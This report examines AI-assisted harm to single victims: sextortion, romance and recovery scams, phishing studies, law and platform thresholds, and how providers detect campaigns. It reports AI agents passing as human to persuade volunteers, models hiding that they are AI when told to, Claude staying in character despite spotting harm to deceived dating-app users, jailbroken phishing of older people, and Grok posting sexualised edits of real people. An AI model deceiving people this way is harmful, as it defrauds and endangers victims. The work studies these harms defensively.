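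Providers notice some of these attempts. NCMEC's 2025 figures include more than 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate child sexual abuse material. The total does not separate uploads of ordinary photographs from uploads of existing abuse images.

A text-model provider might see requests for a teenager's dating profile, flirtatious messages, a translation, or the threat itself. Thorn describes the threats as often formulaic, so an offender can reuse an old one, and the provider might see nothing. Much of what comes before the threat looks innocent on its own. Even an explicit threat is ambiguous, since a frightened victim might paste it into a chatbot and ask what to do. A system that flagged the words without considering who wrote them could treat the victim as the blackmailer.

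A messaging platform can see both sides of the conversation unless it uses end-to-end encryption. Wolbers and colleagues suggest that platforms look for several accounts created quickly on the same device, or one account that contacts many young people at once. Both signs depend on the offender operating at scale. Coffren's examples (a countdown, a list of the victim's friends and a demand for gift cards, all within an hour) would be visible even in a single conversation, and they rarely appear together in an innocent one.

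Generated images leave the platform less time to act. When offenders had to obtain a real image before making a threat, the platform might notice a new account flirting with a teenager and asking for a nude. When the offender already has a fake, the threat may be the first thing the platform can detect, since hash matching will miss a new image.

Offenders may also move the conversation to another platform. About half of the Australian victims who met the offender online said the offender had asked them to switch. NCMEC says offenders now move to private and encrypted apps more quickly, which makes related cases harder to connect. The first platform may then have a record of only a friendly greeting and a request to talk elsewhere.

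The victim sees the threat wherever it arrives, so a platform that makes reporting easy can learn about a case with one offender and one victim even if its automated systems detected nothing. Of the public sextortion reports whose sender NCMEC could identify, 94% came from the child or a parent, usually the child. The platform has to act fast, because in the Australian survey 46% of victims received the first threat within a day of first contact.

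## Fraud tailored to one victim

Unlike sextortion victims, who know from the first threat that someone means to harm them, people losing money to a tailored fraud may believe that a new relationship or investment is going well and have no reason to report it until the money is gone.

Scam groups have needed many workers because it takes time to learn personal details about a victim, such as a recent divorce, and use them in conversation. Language models can now generate much of that conversation. Organised groups in Southeast Asia already use these models every day, but there is much less evidence about offenders who work alone.

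### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into three stages. The ping is the first contact, which appeals to something the target cares about. The zing creates a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about a deal or fear of a fine. The sting is the attempt to get money. One message can cover several stages. Daniel's text to Maria seemed to come from her son, gave her a reason to worry and asked for rent.

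At the ping stage, AI helps an offender find an approach and write it fluently. One group that OpenAI reported on in 2025 often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. AI can also help choose the targets. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a member of a Russian-language hacking forum who had data that malware had stolen from people's computers. He used Claude to sort the websites each victim visited, rank the victim's interests and build a behavioural profile. Anthropic does not report that anyone then defrauded these people.

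The zing, the stage in which a scammer works on the target's emotions, can take weeks, and the scammer has to keep an invented person consistent throughout. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that one group had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fake investment experts, then pasted in messages that appeared to come from targets and asked it to answer in character. Translation matters even more, because it lets a scammer win over someone whose language he doesn't speak.

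For the sting, an offender may need to prove that a debt, a profit or an emergency is real. Image generators can produce a passport, a legal notice or a screenshot of a trading account. A cloned voice can also serve as proof, and a call from a fake "daughter" who says she has been in an accident goes through all three stages in a few minutes.

None of these stages is new. OpenAI found that most of the scammers it banned in 2025 were adding AI to methods they already used, mainly to translate and write messages. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. The true ratio is probably lower, because a scammer asking for a translation is harder to detect than a person asking whether a message is a scam.

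### Organised groups

The first of OpenAI's 2026 cases, Operation Date Bait, very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The group advertised a fake dating and escort service on social media, using ad keywords such as "golf" and "yachts" to reach men interested in luxury. The ads led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers and automated replies continued the conversation until a "mentor" took over and pressed each man to complete a series of tasks, each with a larger payment.

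The group based its final demand on how much each man could pay. It had ChatGPT produce daily reports that included a "kill" value for each target, the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from him at the end. Once a victim had paid all he could, they blocked him. OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but OpenAI based this estimate on what the scammers typed and could not verify it.

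Operation False Witness, also very likely based in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as at least six law firms offering to recover their losses, and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). They promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then asked for fees in advance.

These scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. They also used it to make fake bar association membership cards and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking outside help. ASIS International reports that IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams of all kinds in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion.

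OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that was probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police, often combining several of these. A worker might use a dating profile to win someone's trust and then introduce a fraudulent investment in gold.

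People used some accounts in this network to record workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and a few conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. The person who asks a chatbot for an affectionate message may therefore be a trafficking victim, though OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances.

The largest case by number of people is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas talked to at least 25,000 people. They sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person.

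The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media. Users who had used up their message quota had to buy in-app coins to keep talking. The studio made its money from the conversation itself, whereas the Cambodian groups used conversation to prepare a victim for larger payments.

All four groups used several accounts, and some groups also left internal paperwork, so investigators had evidence they could connect. AI was only part of what the groups needed. For example, OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded to Date Bait.

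### Offenders who work alone

OpenAI says the scammers it finds range from lone actors to organised crime, but the cases it describes in detail involve groups. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. These reports therefore can't show how common lone offenders are, and a single romance scam or false emergency would be unlikely to appear in them.

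A scammer working alone can rent tools like those that groups build. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users, which its operators marketed for romance scams. The bot could improve profile pictures and offered several AI models, and the operators advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the users worked alone.

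Banning the operator of a service like this cuts off everyone who relied on the service, so a provider can stop those users more easily than a person who uses his own chatbot account to write to one victim. Such a person may also need less help, because he may already know the victim, as Daniel knew Maria. The groups in these cases had to learn about strangers.

### Whether a model can win someone's trust

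*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on romance scams. The researchers studied romance-baiting, in which an offender builds an emotional bond with a victim over weeks or months and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of whom were trafficking survivors who had worked in scam compounds.

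In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. The team began asking specifically about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders it interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. The team found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they aren't a random sample. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that using trafficked workers still cost less than paying for automated access to a model.

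To test whether AI could take over the trust-building, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, both of whom the volunteers believed were human. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which wrote short messages, added typing delays and small errors, and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

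The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also gave the AI agent higher trust scores and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. Asking directly would not have helped, because in a separate test, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 never disclosed that they were AI when instructed to hide it.

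This is good evidence that models from early 2025 could pass as a human friend for a week. It is weaker evidence that they would outperform real scammers, who have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI agent and a puzzle game from the human, which may explain part of the gap. The volunteers had agreed to talk for at least 15 minutes a day, but a real target can ignore the first message. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

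*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that did involve money. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. After a text conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A control group had a conversation about something unrelated. On average, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

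The participants were giving away a small bonus to a real charity, so the result can't be used to predict how many people would send thousands of dollars to a stranger. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Even if a scammer's influence faded in the same way, the victim usually couldn't get the first payment back.

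The same team's experiments on political opinions suggest which frauds AI might help most. AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, but its advantage disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at noticing the false ones.

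A scammer posing as a girlfriend would reveal the fraud by sending 300 words within a second, but one posing as a lawyer or investment adviser might be able to send long, detailed replies without raising suspicion. The romance-baiting agent was persuasive with messages of 10 to 30 words, so its success probably came more from attention and warmth than from the amount of information. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test either kind of fraud.

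### Experiments with phishing emails

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. Spear phishing tailors the message to its target, which used to take a lot of work because someone had to research each person.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), researchers sent emails to 112 participants and counted who clicked. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 19 to 28% of recipients, emails that GPT-4 wrote from a few facts about the recipient got 30 to 44%, and emails that people wrote using an expert set of rules got 69 to 79%.

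A year later, the gap had closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested an AI system that gathered public information about each recipient and wrote the email without human help. Its emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails from human experts, while control emails got 12%. When a person could correct the AI's work, the figure rose only to 56%. The two studies used different emails and participants, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the second study shows that AI could do the research and writing about as well as an expert, and current models are much more capable.

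*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer was sent one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

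This study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it does not show that AI-written phishing works better on older people than other phishing. The lower click rate also does not mean that older people are harder to fool than the participants in 2024, because the emails came from general templates with little about the individual, and the volunteers knew they had joined a study about email, which may have made them careful. All three experiments measured only clicks, and a real offender would still have to turn a click into a payment.

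### Reported losses

Official figures cover real losses but don't show clearly where AI was involved. The main American sources are the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FBI's two figures for AI-related fraud are cited here from iTnews.

| Type of fraud | Agency | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Romance and confidence fraud | FBI | $929 million |
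| Romance and confidence fraud with a link to AI | FBI | More than $19 million |
| "Distress scams" using a relative's cloned voice | FBI | More than $5 million |
| Government impersonation | FBI | $798 million |
| Government impersonation | FTC | About $920 million |
| Business impersonation | FTC | Nearly $1 billion |
| All imposter scams | FTC | $3.5 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some losses twice. The FTC's database also includes reports from other government agencies. Both agencies depend on victims coming forward, and an FTC official said that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones (*Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, The Spokesman-Review).

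Losses to romance scams vary widely from one victim to another. The FBI's total comes to about $40,000 per complaint, while an FTC alert republished by Hays Post (2026) gives $2,020 per person. The lower figure is probably a median, which a few very large losses would not affect. According to the alert, reported romance scam losses rose by 22% in 2025.

The FBI's romance category also leaves out much of the damage from romance-baiting. If a victim's new partner led her to a fake trading site, the FBI may count her case as investment fraud instead. The FBI recorded $7.2 billion in losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. It notes that these scams can begin on dating apps, but does not give the share that involved a false romance.

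The FBI first tracked AI as a separate label in the 2025 edition of its report, according to PPC Land, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The FTC's announcement divides imposter losses by whom the scammer impersonated and gives no total for AI.

In the FBI's figures, only about 2% of romance scam losses, or $19 million, had a recorded link to AI. Yet every insider Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described using it at work. Victims often fail to recognise AI, so the $19 million probably reflects the AI use they noticed more than the total amount.

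### Why one message reveals so little

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to translate a message into Portuguese. In it, a woman tells a man that she misses him and hopes his first day back at work went well. A wife working abroad could write this, so refusing to translate it would be unreasonable.

Now suppose that a week earlier the same account had asked for a summary of everything the man had revealed about his job, family and savings, and for translations of messages to two other men under different names. Some days after the original translation, the man suggests asking his brother about an investment. The user requests a gentle reply, and then an image of an account statement showing a profit. The original translation now looks like one step in a fraud. Each of the other requests could also be innocent alone, since people take notes on their dates and make sample financial documents. The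 suspicion comes from the combination of affection, several identities, secrecy and money directed at a real person.

Gressel and colleagues tested how well filters that check messages one at a time detect this kind of fraud. They had GPT-4.1 generate 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days, and specialists in these scams reviewed 40% of them. The team ran every message through three tools that developers can add to their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. A conversation counted as flagged if a tool flagged any message in it.

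Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which use urgent and threatening language, but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, and Perspective flagged 1.6%. The researchers read the flagged messages in these conversations and found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate for romance baiting at zero.

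The experiment shows that a developer who relies on these filters will probably miss a romance scam in its early stages, but the result is less damning than it sounds. OpenAI's and Google's tools look for abusive language, and they missed all the tax scams as well. The generated conversations also stopped before anyone asked for money, so the filters were tested only on the friendliest part of the fraud. AI providers may have other systems for finding fraud among their own users, which this experiment did not test.

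The dating-app case had the same problem with real users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

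Looking at whole conversations would help, but less so when scam groups divide the work. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers build trust and then pass the victim to senior staff, who take the money. The chatbot account used to translate the affectionate messages may therefore contain no mention of payment. A lone offender does both jobs, so if he uses the same account throughout, it may contain the whole sequence from the first greeting to the request for money.

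## Laws and platform rules that depend on audience size

A lone scammer's chat account may contain every step of a fraud, but the company that runs the chatbot does not necessarily have a legal duty to look for it. Rules that assume harm grows with audience size are only part of the reason. Criminal laws, which apply to offenders, rarely require an audience. Laws that apply to companies often have a threshold, but it may be based on the number of people who use a service, the number who could open a post, or deaths and financial losses.

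### Crimes with a single victim

The US federal cyberstalking law, which prosecutors used against James Florence and Brett Dadig, requires a "course of conduct", meaning at least two acts. The offender must intend to harm, harass, intimidate or monitor someone, and the acts must cause a reasonable fear of serious injury or substantial emotional distress. Private messages to one person can meet all of these requirements.

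Extortion and fraud don't require repetition. Under federal law, one message sent across state lines can be extortion if it threatens to damage someone's reputation in order to get money. Wire fraud requires a scheme to get money by deception and an electronic communication that furthers it. The scheme does not have to succeed. If Daniel and Maria lived in different American states, his one text to her could be enough. Scale matters more at sentencing, where federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses and more victims.

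Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime even if the owner never shows it to anyone. Intimate fakes of adults long fell into a legal gap, because many laws applied only to sharing a picture. Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, whether or not anyone shares it. Every US state has some law against sharing intimate images without consent, but many of these laws do not cover images made with AI, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

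The federal Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, fills part of this gap. It makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate image through an online service. For a real image of an adult, Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) lists four conditions:

- The person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the image.
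- The person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

For a "digital forgery", the Act's term for a realistic fake, the first condition is instead that the person did not consent to publication. If the image shows a minor, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire.

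None of these conditions sets a minimum number of viewers, but the Act does not define "publish". A post on a public website clearly counts. Emailing a fake nude to one employer might also count, since defamation law treats telling one other person as publication, but a court could read the word more narrowly. Sending a picture only to the person it shows would be harder to argue as publication.

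A separate offence covers that situation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, it is a crime to threaten publication in order to intimidate, coerce or extort someone, or to cause mental distress. The offender doesn't have to carry out the threat. Elijah Heacock was blackmailed a few months before the Act became law, but a threat like the one he received would now fit this offence.

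Threatening to publish a fake image carries a maximum sentence of 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor, in each case six months less than threatening to publish a real one.

The Act does not make it a crime to create a fake. A man who generates nudes of a colleague and keeps them to himself has not broken it, though he would have broken the law in England and Wales.

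### What triggers a company's duties

Criminal law lets police and prosecutors act once they know about a case. Companies' duties determine whether anyone looks for such cases, removes the material or helps the victim sooner. The main duties apply under very different conditions.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Does a private threat to one person trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, removal | A valid request about a shared intimate image | Not until someone shares the image |
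| EU Digital Services Act, platform rules | Users can make content available to the public | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, top tier | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Only as one example of a wider risk |
| UK Online Safety Act, basic duties | Users can share content with each other | Yes, on most messaging services |
| UK Online Safety Act, categories | User numbers, combined with certain features | No |
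| California's SB 53 | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No |
| California's SB 1119 | A companion chatbot that children can use | Only if the chatbot endangers a child who uses it, or helps that child harm someone |

Under the Take It Down Act, one request from a victim obliges a platform to remove a picture, even if only a few people have seen it. The platform must remove the picture and any identical copies it knows about within 48 hours, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Because this duty covers only identical copies, the victim may have to send another request if the offender generates a slightly different fake, which takes seconds.

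The duty applies to social media, messaging, gaming, and image- or video-sharing services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, according to the FTC's guide for businesses. It does not apply to broadband providers, email services, or sites that mainly offer content they select themselves, according to the National Law Review. So a victim can demand that a messaging app remove a fake, but not that an email provider remove it from an employer's inbox.

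It is less clear whether the definition covers chatbots, because a company whose own model makes a picture for one user may not be providing a forum for users' content. According to Mondaq, the FTC has not clarified the definition's outer limits.

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026, and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It opened a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to submit them. It also recommends that platforms give each request a number so that victims can check its progress.

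Shortly before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to a range of platforms about their responsibilities, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). A template letter from the FTC (2026), dated the day after enforcement began, is a warning to nudify services, judging by its file name. Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports that the agency intends to enforce the law "vigorously". So far these are warnings and preparations, which do not show how quickly platforms respond to a victim whose picture has had only a few viewers.

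US law also requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it. A single image triggers this duty, but the law does not require providers to search for such images.

### The EU's public-content rule and its 45-million-user tier

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), its main law on illegal content online, puts duties on companies in layers. The first layer covers hosting services, which store information that users provide. A hosting service can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. The DSA's recitals, which explain the law, give online stalking and the unlawful sharing of private images as examples of illegal content, and they set no minimum audience.

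Hosting services must also tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens even one person's life or safety, according to the text of the law published by Germany's federal police, the BKA. A later section covers these reports.

The second layer applies only to online platforms, which store information and also disseminate it "to the public". The Council of the EU's text of the law defines this as making information available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". The test is who could see the content, so a public post qualifies even if nobody reads it. An email to 200 chosen people does not qualify.

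According to the recitals, a group counts as public only if it admits people automatically. If a teenager posts a fake nude of a classmate in a school group chat where an administrator chooses who can join, several hundred pupils may see the picture without it legally counting as public.

The DSA's platform rules can apply to one part of an app and not another. In January 2026, the European Commission put WhatsApp in the DSA's top tier because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting messages to a large audience. The app's private messages and calls remain outside the definition of an online platform, according to the Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). The rules therefore cover an announcement to a Channel's followers, but not a private blackmail message to a teenager.

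Two of the platform rules would help individual victims. Platforms must prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that regulators have recognised as experts in finding illegal content. Platforms must also warn and then suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content.

The second rule depends partly on how much illegal content a user posts. A platform has to consider the number of illegal items, their share of the user's posts, how serious they were and, if possible, what the user intended. Someone who posts one devastating fake may not count as a frequent offender. In that case, this article doesn't require the platform to ban them, though it still can under its own terms.

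The top tier covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The threshold counts users of the whole service, so a company above it can still have to consider harms that affect one person at a time. Companies in this tier must assess "systemic risks", including risks to minors, gender-based violence and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being. This could include private stalking if the service makes it easier.

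But a company could describe the general risk well, take reasonable measures and still miss a particular victim, because a risk assessment does not examine each case. The threshold also excludes small services that specialise in abuse. A nudify site with 100,000 users may be much more dangerous per user than a general chatbot, but it is far too small for the top tier.

### Which parts of ChatGPT the EU rules cover

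On August 31, 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first chatbot in the top tier of the Digital Services Act (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). It classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI four months to meet the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

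It is unclear whether the duties that come with ChatGPT's DSA designation cover a conversation in which someone plans a fraud. The designation rests on 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, but many people use the chat function without searching the web, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI must also assess its search engine's "related systems", and they think there is a case for including the chat function.

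OpenAI already includes ordinary chats in its general reporting under the DSA. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists five services:

- ChatGPT Search
- ChatGPT's chat interface
- GPTs, a catalogue of customised chatbots
- the developer forum
- Sora 1, a video generator

This report describes how OpenAI moderated content in 2025, before the designation, so it can't show which functions the top-tier duties cover.

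In 2025, EU member states sent OpenAI no orders under the DSA to act against illegal content or provide information. This is weak evidence that little misuse occurred, because authorities can request user data in other ways and victims rarely know that a chatbot was involved.

Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is also a hosting service because it stores what users type. If regulators accept this, the hosting rules could cover a private prompt with no audience. The argument is weaker for the chatbot's replies. The DSA protects providers from liability for information that users provide but, according to its recitals, not for information from the provider itself. A court would have to decide whose information a generated message is.

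The distinction between search and chat could matter. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If a stalker asks where a woman works, it will probably search the web. It probably won't search when Daniel asks for a message in Luca's style, because he has pasted in everything it needs.

### The UK's limits on scanning private messages

The UK's Online Safety Act also gives large services extra duties, but its basic duties cover services of any size that let users share content with each other. These services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including harassment, stalking, fraud and intimate image abuse. The duties cover private messages on most apps, but not email or ordinary text messages.

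The user thresholds determine which services have additional duties. Category 1 services have the most duties. They have more than 34 million UK users and a system that recommends content, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share other people's content. Category 2B covers services with direct messaging and more than 3 million UK users, and mainly adds transparency reporting. A small messaging app can avoid these duties but still has to deal with stalking.

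The Act is weaker on detecting harm in private messages. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, cannot use its codes of practice to recommend automated scanning of private messages. To decide whether content is private, Ofcom must consider how many people in the UK can access it, what restricts access, and how easily people can share it. Ofcom can order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material in private messages, but it has no equivalent power for stalking or fraud.

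Audience size therefore affects how a company may have to look for a private threat to an adult, but not whether the threat is illegal. Parliament set this limit because scanning for one stalker means scanning everyone else's messages. A later section covers encrypted messages, which a service can't read.

### Thresholds for catastrophic harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

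The incident also has to be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a model committing certain crimes, including extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent that blackmailed teenagers by itself would be committing one of these crimes, but it would have to cause extraordinary harm to reach the threshold.

Separate cases do not count as a single incident. Even if one fraud had caused all the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures, the total would have fallen short of $1 billion.

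New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

SB 53 does have one reporting requirement that harm to a single person can trigger. Developers must report an incident in which they lose control of a model and it causes death or bodily injury. This duty would not apply if a user deliberately used the model to drive someone to suicide, because the developer would not have lost control of it.

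Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters that ordinary criminal and consumer law might not be able to handle, not to prevent stalking. A developer's compliance with SB 53 is therefore almost no evidence of how well it handles one-to-one harm.

### Chatbot laws that protect one child at a time

Laws on companion chatbots can cover private conversations without requiring a large audience. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, applies when one user talks to one chatbot. It requires companion chatbot services to have procedures for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

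SB 1119, which the governor approved on September 10, 2026, goes much further. Its main duties take effect on July 1, 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the risk to them of foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

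The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others, from producing sexual deepfakes of the child or anyone else, and from expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child. If a 15-year-old asked a companion chatbot for a fake nude of a classmate, the law would apply even if nobody else saw the result.

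Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single child who suffers actual harm can also sue over violations of the main safety requirements. Claims for financial harm must exceed $1,000, and claims for emotional harm require serious distress. The law's only size threshold exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032.

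SB 1119 protects children from chatbots they use themselves, so it still leaves out most of the victims in the earlier sections. A boy blackmailed by an adult who uses a chatbot isn't that chatbot's user, and neither is a woman whose former partner uses one to plan his next visit. The law requires a way for outsiders to report incidents to the operator, but only incidents that concern a risk to child users.

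### How platforms decide what to review first

Even if a law covers a private message, a moderator may not see it for a long time. Large platforms have more suspicious content than their staff can read, so they rank it. Meta, for example, has said it considers how severe the harm could be, how likely the content is to break its rules, and how quickly it is spreading. Views and shares help a platform estimate how many more people will see something if nobody removes it.

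Suppose a platform ranks content by multiplying the chance of a violation by a severity score and the expected number of views. A public insult with a 50% chance of breaking the rules, a severity of 2 out of 10, and 40,000 expected views scores 40,000. A private blackmail message with a 90% chance, a severity of 10, and one expected view scores 9. The blackmail's severity score would have to increase more than 4,000-fold for it to outrank the insult. Real ranking systems are more complicated, but any system that gives this much weight to views will have a similar problem.

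Ranking content by views makes sense when the harm comes from many people seeing it, as with a false rumour about an election. In sextortion, only the victim has to see the message, and they have usually seen it before a moderator does.

User reports can create the same bias. If one in a thousand viewers reports a post, the insult gets 40 reports, while the blackmail gets one at most. A platform that waits for several reports before acting may never review the blackmail. The platform could instead consider the share of viewers who reported the content, which is 100% if the victim reports a private message. It can also put severe categories in their own queue, so that a credible threat of blackmail doesn't wait behind a widely seen insult. Neither change would help a victim who is too frightened to report.

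Published metrics can make companies care even less about private cases. Meta estimates the prevalence of harmful content as a share of all views, and YouTube publishes a similar figure. Stopping one blackmail message has no visible effect on these figures, unlike removing a post that would have had a million views. The figures describe what an average viewer sees, so a platform needs a separate measure of how well it protects individual targets.

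### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, and asked xAI's chatbot Grok to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted many of the altered pictures in the same public threads. Each picture targeted a particular person, as in one-to-one harm, but anyone could see the request, the account that made it and the result.

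Journalists could collect examples without waiting for victims to contact them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first restricted image generation to paying users, then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes. On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission already had the power to supervise X as a very large platform.

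The threat to Elijah Heacock, by contrast, stayed in his private messages. Visibility may help explain the quick response to Grok, but the number of pictures, the involvement of children and the prominence of X's owner, Elon Musk, would also have attracted attention.

The scandal also showed that the law could treat the same image differently depending on where someone made it. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January, but said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's standalone service because of the way the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. Later that month, the UK government said it would change the law to cover all chatbots.

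## How AI providers find campaigns, and why lone offenders escape

Where the law does not require an AI provider to look for misuse, the provider decides what to look for. OpenAI and Anthropic both have threat-intelligence teams that investigate who is abusing their services and how. Most of the cases they publish are campaigns, meaning coordinated activity across many accounts, messages or targets. Campaigns leave traces that a lone offender using one ordinary account does not leave.

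### The traces a campaign leaves

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, partner organisations and public sources. A lead may concern only one account, so investigators look for other accounts that the same people control.

Providers can connect accounts through shared infrastructure. Anthropic traced one reseller's logins to proxies (servers that hide a user's real location) that a banned group of accounts had also used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

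Providers can recognize other campaigns by their repetition. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but used a program that repeatedly requested output in the same format, with 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic lists that format among the signs that identify the operation.

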